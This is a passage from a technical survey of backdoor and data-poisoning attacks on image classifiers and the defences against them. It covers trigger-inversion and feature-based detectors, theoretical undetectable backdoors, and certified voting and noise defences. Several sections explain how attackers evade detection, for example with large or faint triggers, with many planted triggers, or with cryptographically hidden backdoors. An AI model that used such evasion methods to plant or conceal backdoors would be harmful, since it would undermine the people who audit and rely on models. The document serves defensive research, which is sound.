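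The penalty uses the ℓ1 norm of the mask alone. For a fully opaque patch, this norm equals the number of pixels covered, whatever their colours. Later papers describe the method differently. Khaddaj and colleagues write that it assumes a trigger with a small ℓ2 norm. This difference matters because an ℓ2 limit on colour changes favours faint patterns spread over the image, while the mask penalty favours patterns that cover few pixels. Dunnett and colleagues give the ℓ1 penalty but describe the mask as binary, although the original allows partial opacity. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) describes a maximum trigger size, but the original has a penalty and no fixed maximum.

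Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The trigger in four of them was a white square covering about 1% of the image, and the other two had triggers covering 7%. All six scored above 3, and their clean versions all scored below 2.

The patterns that trigger inversion found worked about as well as the attackers' triggers but were often smaller. In one face recognition model, the original trigger covered 576 pixels and the recovered mask had a size of 171. In another, the original covered 3,481 pixels, and the recovered mask had a size of 311 and was in a different part of the image. Trigger inversion therefore finds a small pattern that the model reacts to, which may not be the one the attacker planted.

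### Larger triggers can escape

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested how large a trigger the method could detect by enlarging the white square on 32×32 images of traffic signs from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels. Beyond 14×14, about 19% of the image, the target label no longer stood out. The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for a face dataset with 1,283 people. The researchers attribute the difference to the number of labels, since clean labels tend to need larger patterns in a model with many classes.

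An attacker facing only this detector would therefore prefer a large patch, but a person would easily notice a patch covering a fifth of a traffic sign. A faint pattern over the whole image can avoid both problems. To move every value of a mid-grey 32×32 image by 8/255, the mask needs an opacity of about 0.063 at all 1,024 pixels, which gives an ℓ1 size of about 64. An opaque 3×3 patch has a size of 9. The noise is much harder to see, yet it counts as seven times larger in the search. (The model might still react to some smaller pattern, which the search could find instead.)

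A mask and a fixed pattern cannot describe a warp, because a warp changes each image differently. For each dataset, Wang, Mei and colleagues tested five inversion methods on ten models backdoored with the WaNet warp and ten clean models.

| Method | Digits: backdoored models found | Digits: clean models flagged | Traffic signs: backdoored models found | Traffic signs: clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
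| ABS | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepInspect | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| TABOR | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| K-arm | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

Their own method, FeatureRE, relies on the observation that a working trigger pushes certain internal features to similar values, whatever else the image shows. A small neural network transforms each clean image, and the search adjusts that network until the transformed images share such feature values and receive the target label. The method still assumes limits on size, because the transformed image must stay close to the original in mean squared error and the shared features must be a limited part of the whole. But the change can differ from image to image and cover every pixel.

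Abad and colleagues also found that Neural Cleanse and two other detectors generally detected the patch trigger from BadNets but missed successful attacks that used the faint noise trigger from Narcissus.

An attacker can also hide a small trigger by planting others. When Wang, Yao and colleagues gave more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels their own triggers, the outlier test could no longer reliably identify the infected labels because small masks had become common. The searches still found a smaller mask for every infected label than for any clean one.

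The standard search can also miss a source-specific backdoor because it looks for one pattern that works on images from every class. The defender can search each pair of source and target labels separately, but this multiplies the computation by the number of labels. Even the standard search took 5.2 hours on the 1,283-person model, or 1.3 hours when it stopped early on unpromising labels.

### False alarms in untampered models

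Natural backdoors, and milder weaknesses of the same kind, can make a clean model look tampered with. Trigger inversion favors small patterns, so it tends to find these weaknesses. A clean model fails the outlier test if one of its labels is much easier to reach than the rest.

In the original *Neural Cleanse* experiments, the test flagged none of the clean models, but it wrongly flagged 24 labels in two of the backdoored models, 23 of them in the model that recognizes 1,283 people. Wang, Yao and colleagues considered these false alarms harmless because the labels were more vulnerable than others, and repairing them lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. That is reasonable for a developer who wants a more robust model, but less helpful for a customer who wants to know whether a supplier is dishonest.

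The number of labels also affects the risk of a false alarm. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of clean labels would score above 2 by chance, or about one label out of 43 and 29 out of 1,283. The clean models had far fewer high scores than this, so their mask sizes evidently did not follow a bell curve, but a fixed threshold still gives a model with many labels more chances of a false alarm.

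In the warp experiments, TABOR flagged five of the 20 backdoored models and four of the 20 clean ones, so it barely distinguished the two.

### Does it matter which norm the search uses?

In their 2024 benchmark of methods for removing backdoors, Dunnett and colleagues found little sign that a search limited by ℓ1 does better against patch triggers, or that one limited by ℓ2 does better against faint noise. Both should be true if the mask penalty favours small patches. An ℓ1 limit gave no clear advantage over ℓ2 against patches, and methods with an ℓ2 limit still struggled with two triggers spread over the whole image.

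The benchmark was not a controlled comparison of norms. It included only one of the three methods classed as ℓ1, Neural Cleanse, and tested it only on CIFAR-10. The other two were left out because they require advance knowledge of the target label and the trigger's rough size and position. One of the five methods classed as ℓ2, AWN, has an ℓ1 limit in the paper's own description. The methods also differed in how they repaired the model after finding a pattern, so a poor result could come from the repair rather than the search. A direct test would change the norm in a single method and keep everything else the same.

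Dunnett and colleagues do identify a specific problem with ℓ2 searches, which is that ordinary adversarial examples satisfy the same limit. A search that may choose a different small change for each image will nearly always find one that causes a mistake, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Researchers have tried three ways around this:

- AWN and i-BAU require one change to work on all images. In the benchmark, both removed backdoors less reliably than the best methods.
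- PBE relies on a bias in backdoored models, whose mistakes on adversarial examples tend to go to the attacker's target label. In the original experiments, at most 61% of the mistakes did so.
- SAU compares the original model with the partly repaired one and keeps only changes that make both give the same wrong label. This was one of the two most reliable methods in the benchmark.

### Looking for the backdoor inside the model

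A trigger that changes an image only slightly must still have a large effect inside the model, or the output wouldn't change. Near the last layer, the triggered image's features must be close enough to those of the target class for the model to assign the image to that class. Earlier layers can amplify a faint pattern, so a clean image and its triggered copy can be close in pixels but far apart in feature space.

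Abad and colleagues contrast two attacks. WaNet's warp is hard to see in the image but stands out in the model's features. Adap-Blend uses a more visible pattern that is harder to find in the features, partly because the attack includes cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. These keep the model from relying on the trigger alone, and the features of poisoned images blend in with those of clean ones.

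Detectors that inspect training data often look for such differences in features, usually by comparing images with the same label. Ordinary variation among those images makes poisoned ones harder to identify. For example, the features of a photo of a dog in snow can be farther from the average for dog images than those of a poisoned image.

One recent detector tries to account for that variation first. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, assume a defender who has the whole training set and 30 trusted images of each class. The method works as follows:

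1. Train a classifier on the suspect data and record the features h of each image at a late layer.
2. Reconstruct those features as a weighted average of the features of the trusted images with the same label. The weights differ for each image, but they can't be negative and must add up to 1.
3. Subtract the reconstruction from h. The remainder r is whatever the trusted images could not explain.
4. In each class, look for a group of images whose remainders share a common shift u. Flag the class if its shift is much stronger than those of the other classes.
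5. In a flagged class, score each image by how far r extends in the direction of u, and remove the images that score higher than trusted images normally would.

The shared direction used in the last two steps matters more for detection than the size of the remainder r. When Yang, Huang and colleagues scored images by the size of r alone, the share of poisoned images found fell from 99.7% to 70.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.9% to 16.0% on CIFAR-100. An unusual but clean photograph can also have a large remainder, whereas poisoned images all deviate in a similar direction.

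The next table shows the share of poisoned images that each of six of the nine detectors they compared found on CIFAR-10 when 1% of the training set was poisoned.

| Detector | Signal it uses | Visible patch | Blended image | Fewer colours (BppAttack) | Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | Changes in predictions when parts of the network are switched off | 100% | 91.8% | 96.8% | 90.4% |
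| Beatrix | Unusual combinations of features | 62.4% | 96.2% | 98.4% | 40.8% |
| AGPD | Directions of gradients inside the network | 70.8% | 97.8% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Confusion Training | Images that remain easy to learn after the defender adds wrong labels | 95.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | Outliers in the features | 94.8% | 99.8% | 98.0% | 83.4% |
| SCR | A shift that trusted images cannot explain | 98.2% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |

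Visible triggers were not consistently easier to detect. Beatrix found nearly all the images with subtly reduced colours but missed more than a third of those with a visible patch, while Confusion Training found most of the patched images and none of those with reduced colours. PSBD wrongly flagged between 11% and 23% of the clean images, while the other methods flagged less than 6%. SPECTRE had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images.

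SCR found at least 98% of the poisoned images in every test across 12 attacks and three datasets, and it flagged no class in the three clean datasets. After the researchers removed the suspicious images and retrained the model, the average attack success rate was below 1%. Without the class-level check, SCR flagged 47% to 63% of all clean images, because clean classes also contain groups of images with a common shift.

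When poisoning is rare, a detector with a low false alarm rate can still discard many clean images. In the test with the visible patch, SCR wrongly flagged 1.02% of the clean images, or about 505, slightly more than the 491 poisoned images it found. If the wrongly flagged images all came from the target class, that class lost about a tenth of its clean images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the target class after retraining averaged 92.95%, compared with 95.26% when the researchers removed exactly the poisoned images.

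The method assumes the attacker has only one target label. Like the outlier test in Neural Cleanse, its class-level check could fail if many classes contained poison. It also requires the training data, so someone who has only downloaded a model can't use it. In their main comparison, Yang, Huang and colleagues tested only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time, so those results don't show how well SCR finds triggers too weak to work reliably.

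### Looking for the backdoor in the weights

Someone who has only the model can examine its weights. There, a smaller trigger may even leave a stronger trace. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding a change δ to the input alters the output by at most

‖Wδ‖₂ ≤ σ(W)·‖δ‖₂,

where σ(W) is the largest factor by which W can stretch any change. If the layer already stretches δ as much as it can, an attacker who halves δ needs to double σ(W) to get the same effect. Manoj and Blum's result on linear classifiers has the same basis, since a classifier that can't react sharply can't learn a tiny trigger.

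One method, CLP, needs no images. It calculates this stretching factor for each channel, a part of a layer that responds to one kind of pattern, and switches off channels whose factor is more than three standard deviations above the layer's average. However, ordinary networks already react strongly to small changes, as adversarial examples show, so an attacker may not need to increase the factor much. Dunnett and colleagues also point out that most channels react to the trigger at least slightly, so they don't divide neatly into clean and backdoored ones. In their tests, CLP's effect varied greatly with the type of network, and on one type it substantially reduced clean accuracy.

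Another method, BNP, uses the averages and variances that many networks store during training. If the training data contained triggers, the stored values may differ from those that clean images produce. BNP switches off the channels with the largest differences. It worked well against BppAttack but did worse than any other leading method against blended images.

### What researchers test detectors on

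The results in these papers depend heavily on the choice of attacks and datasets. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the 183 defence papers they reviewed used MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% used ImageNet-1K. The five most common test attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier. Only nine papers measured how well the attacks were hidden in the image, the features or the weights. So it is often unclear whether a detector failed on a small trigger because of its size or because the attack also changed something else.

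More than half of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, but such a test is convincing only if the attack is a serious attempt to defeat the detector. An attacker who knows how a detector works can often design a backdoor that violates the detector's main assumption.

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments with published defences. Many defences that did well on small images failed on ImageNet-1K, where they left the backdoor working, ruined the model's accuracy or ran out of time. Only Metasift kept the attack success rate there at about 1% or less with useful accuracy. One method that did well against difficult attacks still left the simple BadNets patch with a success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100.

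Some defences also damaged models that had no backdoor. On untampered CIFAR-100 models, average clean accuracy after applying a defence ranged from 3.6% to 82.4%. The researchers used each method's default settings, which probably made some defences look worse than they would with careful tuning. But a real defender would struggle to tune them, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger.

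### Can software tell a trigger from an ordinary feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that better engineering alone can't solve the detection problem, because a trigger may be indistinguishable from a feature that belongs in the data. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the correct labels unchanged. Models trained on these photographs became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else, so the hats worked as a trigger. A detector that removed these photographs would also have to remove them from a dataset whose owner had included them with no intent to attack.

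A second example uses an unmodified training set. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model label the whole picture "tennis ball". Earlier researchers found that adding antlers to non-deer CIFAR-10 images makes models more likely to classify them as "deer". These patterns are backdoors by most definitions, even though no attacker planted them.

They conclude that every defence must make assumptions about the data or the attack, and they sort existing defences by what they assume:

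- Some assume that poisoned and clean images have clearly different features. Attacks such as Adap-Blend violate this.
- Some assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape. The hats violate this.
- Some assume that poisoned images don't help the model classify clean ones. A clean-label attack can violate this, because a poisoned dog photograph still teaches the model something about dogs.
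- Some, including those that provide certificates, assume that the features needed for good accuracy appear in more training images than the attacker can alter. Rare but important features violate this.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature here is anything that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Let g(k) be the average output of models on images with the feature when exactly k of their training images have it. The output measures how strongly a model favours the label that the image has in the training set. The feature's strength is the effect of one more such training image:

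s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Suppose p training images carry the trigger, and each model trains on a random half of the data, so it sees about k = p/2 of them. The assumption is that, at this k, the trigger is stronger than every other feature that exactly p images share, by at least a fixed margin. This does not depend on the trigger's size, because a bright square and a faint pattern are equally strong if they change the model's behaviour equally fast.

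The argument for the assumption starts from the premise that the attack succeeds. Without poisoned images, the model should rarely give the attacker's label to triggered inputs, so g(0) is low. With all p poisoned images, it should usually give that label, so g(p) is high. So g must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p. If another feature were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

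To measure these effects, they trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set, and estimated how much each training image affected the output on every other image. Poisoned images reinforce one another, so the algorithm looks for a group of images that influence one another unusually strongly. Finding the best group exactly would take too much computation, so they ran approximate searches repeatedly and removed the highest-scoring 10% of the training set, or 20% in one case.

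Models retrained using the strongest-feature method classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly in all eight attacks tested, compared with 11% to 76% without a defence. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. A competing method, based on the assumption that poison doesn't help with clean images, did slightly better in six of the eight tests. The strongest-feature method did clearly better in the other two, both clean-label attacks without the extra change that makes images harder to classify. In one of them, accuracy on triggered images was 84.66%, compared with 71.27% for the competing method.

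The assumption failed at first in one test with 5% of the images poisoned. The models learned the trigger so well from half the poisoned images that adding another made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead of halves solved the problem. The original argument shows only that the output rises steeply somewhere between 0 and p, not necessarily at p/2. A real defender wouldn't know p and would have to try several subset sizes, training many thousands of models for each.

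Ranking images by their mutual influence can show a developer which ones to inspect first, but it can't establish that an attack took place, because a clean dataset also has a strongest feature. A developer who always removes the top 10% will sometimes delete legitimate images, perhaps including the only examples of something rare.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Two theoretical papers study what a defender could achieve with any possible detector. One of them, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), assumes that the attacker trains the model for the victim. This attacker controls much more than a few training images, and keeps a secret key with which they can change the classification of any input by altering that input slightly.

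Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a hidden check to the model so that it gives the attacker's answer if an input contains a valid signature and behaves normally otherwise. Someone who can only send inputs to the model can't feasibly find an input on which it behaves differently from the same model without the check, because that would require forging a signature. Even someone who has seen triggered inputs can't make new ones. A search like Neural Cleanse would also fail, because no single pattern triggers the backdoor on every image.

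A person who can read the code or weights might notice the signature check. A second construction hides the backdoor even from that person, but it works only for certain kinds of model. One of these, random Fourier features, trains a simple classifier on the outputs of randomly chosen functions of the input. The attacker trains the model normally on honest data but secretly chooses the "random" functions. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honest model, even with full access to the weights and training data. The proof doesn't cover ordinary deep networks or attackers who can only poison data.

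*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a different contest, in which the trigger is a single input selected at random rather than chosen by the attacker. The attacker can replace the original model with any other model of the same general type, but the new model must give a different answer on the trigger and agree with the original almost everywhere else. The defender receives a model and one input and has to decide whether that input is the trigger.

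Because the trigger is chosen at random, the defender may be able to detect the backdoor if models of that type are easy to learn. The defender can label many random inputs with the suspect model and train a fresh model on them. The trigger is unlikely to be among those inputs, so the fresh model will probably give the original answer on it, and the disagreement between the two models exposes the backdoor. The paper proves that efficient defence is always possible in this setting when the models can be learned efficiently, and sometimes possible even when they cannot. For general programs of moderate size, however, cryptographic methods that scramble a program while preserving its behaviour can make efficient detection impossible.

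Neither paper's guarantee of undetectability depends on the trigger being small. Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor needs only a slight change to the input, but it is undetectable because of the secret key. In Christiano and colleagues' contest, the trigger is a complete input, and the defender doesn't measure its distance from anything.

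## What protection is possible when the changes are bounded?

A developer who assumes limits on the attacker can sometimes prove that no attack within those limits could have changed a particular prediction. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a system classifies correctly and with a certificate for a stated attack size.

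Most certificates against poisoning come from training many models on different versions of the data and combining their predictions by vote. These versions can limit the number of poisoned examples that a model is trained on, hide small changes under noise, or both.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into k parts with no examples in common and train one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part, and in their experiments it used the sum of the image's pixel values. Because the assignment depends only on the example itself, adding or deleting one example affects only one part and so at most one model's vote.

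Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning label c, and n_c′ the number for the strongest other label, with one vote added if that label would win a tie. The prediction cannot change if the attacker inserts or deletes at most

ρ = ⌊(n_c − n_c′) / 2⌋

examples. The division by two is there because a model that switches from the winner to its rival narrows the gap by two votes. Suppose 1,000 models look at a handwritten digit, and 620 vote for "7" and 300 for "1". Ties go to the lower label, so the "1" gets an extra vote, and ρ is 159. Altering an existing image counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the same vote protects against 79 altered images.

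The formula places no limit on how much each example changes. The developer also doesn't need a clean copy of the data, because if the training set contains at most ρ insertions or deletions, the clean set is within ρ insertions or deletions of it, and training on the clean set must give the same prediction.

The table shows the largest attack against which Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images. The figures for label flips come from a version of their method in which every model learns from all the training images but uses only the labels in its own part.

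| Dataset | Inserted or deleted images | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | over 500 | over 600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | over 300 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

A certificate that covers nine insertions or deletions covers four altered images, because each alteration counts as one deletion and one insertion. The 3×3 patch attack by Yang, Miller and Kesidis altered 50 CIFAR-10 images, so it falls well outside this certificate.

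The gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 may be hard to close. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to predict correctly, a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisons roughly proportional to N/n. A learner may need only a few dozen images to recognise a handwritten digit, but it needs many more to recognise animals in photographs. If the conjecture holds, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Better certificates would then have to come mostly from models that learn from less data, or from narrower assumptions about the attacker.

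Voting also protects against backdoors if the trigger would fail without poisoned training data, which *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) assumes. This condition is needed because the certificate only guarantees that the poisoned ensemble gives an image with the trigger the same label as a clean ensemble would. A small white square usually meets the condition, but an adversarial patch or a natural backdoor does not, because it fools clean models too.

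### Voting over random bags

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, train each model on a "bag" of k examples drawn at random from the training set. If m of the n training examples are poisoned and the draws are with replacement, a bag contains at least one poisoned example with probability

1 − (1 − m/n)^k.

The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned example in a bag gives the attacker full control of that model's vote. The attacker could then move those votes from the leading label to a rival, so the prediction is safe if the gap between their vote shares is more than twice the probability that a bag contains poison. If each bag holds 100 images and 100 of MNIST's 60,000 images are poisoned, about 15% of bags contain poison, and a gap of 31 percentage points is enough. Jia and colleagues reached a certified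 accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST against 100 arbitrary changes.

Nobody can train a model on every possible bag, so the developer has to estimate the vote shares from a sample, and the certificate holds only with high probability, such as 99.9%. Partition voting gives certificates without this uncertainty, and Levine and Feizi report that they are also larger for the median image on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

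### Hiding small changes under noise

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) assumes a limit on the size of the changes. It adds random Gaussian noise to every training image, trains a model on the result, and repeats this 1,000 times with fresh noise. The final prediction is the majority vote of these models. If a trigger is much fainter than the noise, the noisy datasets look almost the same with or without it, so the vote counts barely change.

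Let p_A be a lower bound on the leading label's vote share and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function. With noise of standard deviation σ, the prediction is the same as without the changes δᵢ if

√(Σ‖δᵢ‖₂²) < (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

The left side adds up the changes to the whole training set. If r images carry the same trigger, the permitted size of that trigger is proportional to 1/√r.

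The number of models also limits the result. Even if all 1,000 agree, a developer who wants 99.9% confidence can conclude only that the true vote share is at least 99.3%. With σ = 0.5, the right side is then at most about 1.23. If the change is spread equally over 50 images, this allows an ℓ2 change of 0.17 to each. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white is a change of 1.

Weber and colleagues used triggers with an ℓ2 size of 0.1. They retrained pretrained networks on small samples of each dataset and tested only triggered images that had fooled an ordinarily trained model. Certified accuracy was 23% to 24% on MNIST, 24% to 25% on CIFAR-10, and 9% to 16% on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. The method classified about 40% of the MNIST images correctly, so the proof covered a little over half of its correct classifications. Activation clustering, a detection method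 that provides no proof, did better on MNIST, with up to 64%.

The RAB certificate does not cover wrong labels, because it compares the prediction with that of models trained on the original images with the attacker's labels. Wrong labels can do damage by themselves. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes label-flipping attacks that worked even against training methods designed to resist them.

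*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) added noise to both the training data and the test input. On a subset of MNIST, it found that this approach could certify robustness against backdoor attacks, but that existing noise methods had limited effect.

BagFlip, which Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni published in 2022, combines bags with noise suited to an ℓ0 limit. After drawing a bag, it gives each pixel value a fixed probability of being replaced by a random one. The certificate depends on how many values the attacker changed, not on how much each one changed, so it suits patches. BagFlip applies noise to the label as if it were another pixel. Rose and Oprea point out that it can therefore certify against label-changing attacks only if a pixel has as many possible values as there are classes, which rules out black-and-white images in ten classes.

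### Combining both limits

Rose and Oprea's method, published in October 2026, also draws bags and adds noise, but it allows many kinds of noise and a separate limit for each part of their threat vector. The derivation is simplest when the noise is Gaussian and the attacker makes ℓ2-bounded changes to training images but not to labels or test inputs.

1. Measure how much the attack can change what the models see. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose the attack shifts the distribution of noisy bags by at most τ. Then no label's vote share can change by more than τ. The leading label can lose τ and a rival can gain τ, so the prediction is safe if the gap between their shares is more than 2τ.
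2. Group the bags by s, the number of poisoned examples they contain. Each of the k draws picks a poisoned example with probability m_p/n, so s follows a binomial distribution, P(s).
3. Compare a poisoned bag with the clean bag from the same draws. They differ in s images, each by at most ε_f, so their total ℓ2 distance is at most ε_f√s. After adding Gaussian noise to both, the total variation distance between them is at most 2Φ(ε_f√s / 2σ) − 1.
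4. Average over the groups. The distance between two mixtures is never more than the average distance between their matching parts, so τ is at most

Σ P(s)·[2Φ(ε_f√s / 2σ) − 1].

If ε_f is unlimited, the bracket equals 1 for every bag that contains any poison, and the sum becomes the probability in Jia and colleagues' certificate.

### A worked example

Suppose the attacker poisons 1% of the training set, each bag holds 50 examples, ε_f = 1 and σ = 0.5. The bracket then simplifies to 2Φ(√s) − 1.

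| Poisoned examples in the bag (s) | Share of bags | Distance after noise | Contribution to τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30.6% | 0.683 | 0.209 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 0.843 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 0.917 | 0.011 |
| 4 or more | 0.2% | about 0.96 | 0.002 |

Before rounding, the contributions add up to 0.285, so the leading label needs a gap of 0.57. Without a limit on the size of the changes, τ is the share of bags with any poison, which is 0.395, and the gap has to be 0.79. If only two labels receive votes, the limit lowers the share of votes that the winner needs from about 89.5% to 78.5%.

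Repeating the calculation for other limits shows how quickly the benefit disappears.

| Limit on each change (ε_f, in ℓ2) | τ | Vote gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.165 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.285 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.381 | 0.76 |
| None | 0.395 | 0.79 |

The example assumes that the attacker replaces existing training examples without adding any, keeps their labels, and does not change the test input. It also assumes that the vote shares are known exactly. With a finite number of models, the developer has to estimate them cautiously, which raises the gap needed in practice. Noise also makes the models less accurate, so a smaller required gap doesn't help if the models no longer agree.

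A trigger makes certification much harder because it is present every time a model votes, while the poison affects only some of the bags. If the attacker may also change the test input by up to ε_te, the developer adds noise to that input too, and √(ε_f²s + ε_te²) replaces ε_f√s in the formula. With ε_te = 1 and everything else unchanged, τ rises to 0.753 and the gap would have to be 1.51, which is impossible because vote shares cannot differ by more than 1. Doubling the noise to σ = 1 lowers the required gap to 0.89.

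Total variation gives a simple bound but not the best one. Rose and Oprea use a related family of measures, hockey-stick divergences, which compare the probability of an event under one distribution with β times its probability under the other, for every β. Suppose the attacker leaves the training data alone and changes the test input by 1, with σ = 0.5. Total variation then certifies nothing, but the full family gives a certificate if the winner has more than 97.7% of the votes and the runner-up has the rest.

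### Results and cost

On MNIST, with bags of 100 and σ = 0.5, Rose and Oprea could certify predictions against considerably more poisoned images when ε_f was 1 than when it was unlimited. By ε_f = 2 the advantage was almost gone, much as in the worked example. A white 3×3 square on a black MNIST background has an ℓ2 size of 3, so for an ordinary patch trigger the size limit adds almost nothing to plain bagging. The limit does help against fainter changes, such as moving every pixel value by 8/255, which has an ℓ2 size of about 0.9.

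They also tested clean-label backdoors on MNIST-17, which contains only the digits 1 and 7. The attacker could change each poisoned image and the test image by up to 1. With 2% of the training set poisoned, certified accuracy was still above 45%, while RAB's had already fallen to zero at much lower rates. That 2% is 260 of the 13,007 training images, and changing each by 1 gives a total ℓ2 change of about 16 over the whole dataset. RAB would need enough noise to mask all of it. A bag of 100 images contains two poisoned ones on average, and their combined change is about 1.4.

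Random label noise improved on plain bagging only in the tasks with two classes. In one of these, MNIST-17, Rose and Oprea certified some predictions even when up to 3.5% of the examples were poisoned, including their labels. In tasks with ten classes, the noise destroyed too much of the information the models needed.

The method requires 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Each model trains on a small bag, so training takes less computation than the number of models suggests. For MNIST, 10,000 bags of 100 images contain a million images, about 17 times the training set. The developer also has to run all the models on every new input, which may be the greater burden for a service with many users.

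Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, reduce the training cost by combining Levine and Feizi's partitions with noise on the test input alone. If the attacker can affect r of N partitions, and the trigger shifts the noisy test input by at most τ_te in total variation, the combined shift is at most

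r/N + (1 − r/N)·τ_te.

The first term counts every affected model as lost, and the second accounts for the trigger's effect on the others. The developer trains the N models once and can reuse them for every certificate. Unlike Rose and Oprea's guarantee, this one also covers attackers who add or remove examples.

### Exact answers for very small models

The voting certificates are conservative because they treat each model as a black box. A model might withstand several poisoned examples, but the proof assumes its vote is lost after one. A more precise method has to track how the altered data affects training.

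*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes limits on how far any permitted attack could move the model's parameters, and updates these limits at each training step. The limits can cover either bounded changes to the training data or arbitrary replacements of a few training examples. They are always valid, but approximation error accumulates during training, and the final range can become too wide to be useful as a guarantee.

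Sosnin and colleagues avoid approximation by writing the attack, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Some of its variables are yes-or-no choices, such as whether the attacker alters a particular example, which makes it a mixed-integer program. Each solution the solver finds is a working attack, and each upper bound it proves is a certificate that no permitted attack can do more damage. When the damage from an attack it has found equals the upper bound, the developer knows exactly how much damage the worst attack can do.

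So far this works only on tiny problems. The three datasets in the February 2026 paper had between 80 and 320 training examples, and every model had a single linear layer. On one dataset, with 100 points in two classes, the solver could prove which attack was worst within an hour only when fewer than six labels were flipped. For larger attacks, its certificates were still valid but not exact. Earlier approximate methods certified an accuracy of 0% in all of the paper's experiments. The solver's guarantee applies only to one random starting point and one order of the training examples.

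*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) restricts the attacker to flipping labels and looks for, for each prediction, the largest number of flips that cannot change it. The method applies to partition ensembles as well as single networks, so an ensemble's certificate can account for member models that withstand more than one wrong label.

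### Certified detection

A certificate can also guarantee that a detector will notice a backdoor. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) adds random noise to one image from each class and measures how strongly the model's predictions concentrate on a single label. Noise added to an image from any class tends to push a backdoored model towards the target label. The alarm threshold is set using separately trained clean models, which gives a probabilistic limit on false alarms.

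Detection is guaranteed if the trigger is small enough and still works under enough noise. An attacker can therefore escape the guarantee by using a larger trigger, which also helps against trigger inversion. The guarantee covers only detection, so the developer still has to repair or discard the model.

### Adversarial training

Certificates remain weak or expensive for large models, so developers also use defences without proofs for the final prediction. One candidate is adversarial training. For training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the developer minimises

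Σ max L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), where each maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

There is a simple argument that this should help against bounded clean-label poisons. Suppose the attacker has changed x into x̃, with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε. The original image then lies within the region that the developer searches around x̃, so

max L(f(x̃ + δ), y) ≥ L(f(x), y).

A model with a low adversarial loss on the poisoned image therefore has a low loss on the clean image that the developer never saw. This fits the results on unlearnable examples, where adversarial training restored much of the lost accuracy. The argument requires correct labels, a bound at least as large as the attacker's, and a search that comes close to the true maximum loss. It applies only to accuracy on clean images, not to images with a trigger.

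Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that adversarial training made models more vulnerable to backdoors with patch triggers. They pasted a small patch onto 5% of the training images, all from the target class, and left the labels unchanged. On ImageNet, the 5% must be a share of the target class, because an average class makes up only 0.1% of the images. Adversarial training used bounds of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets.

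| Dataset | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 90% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 55.5% |

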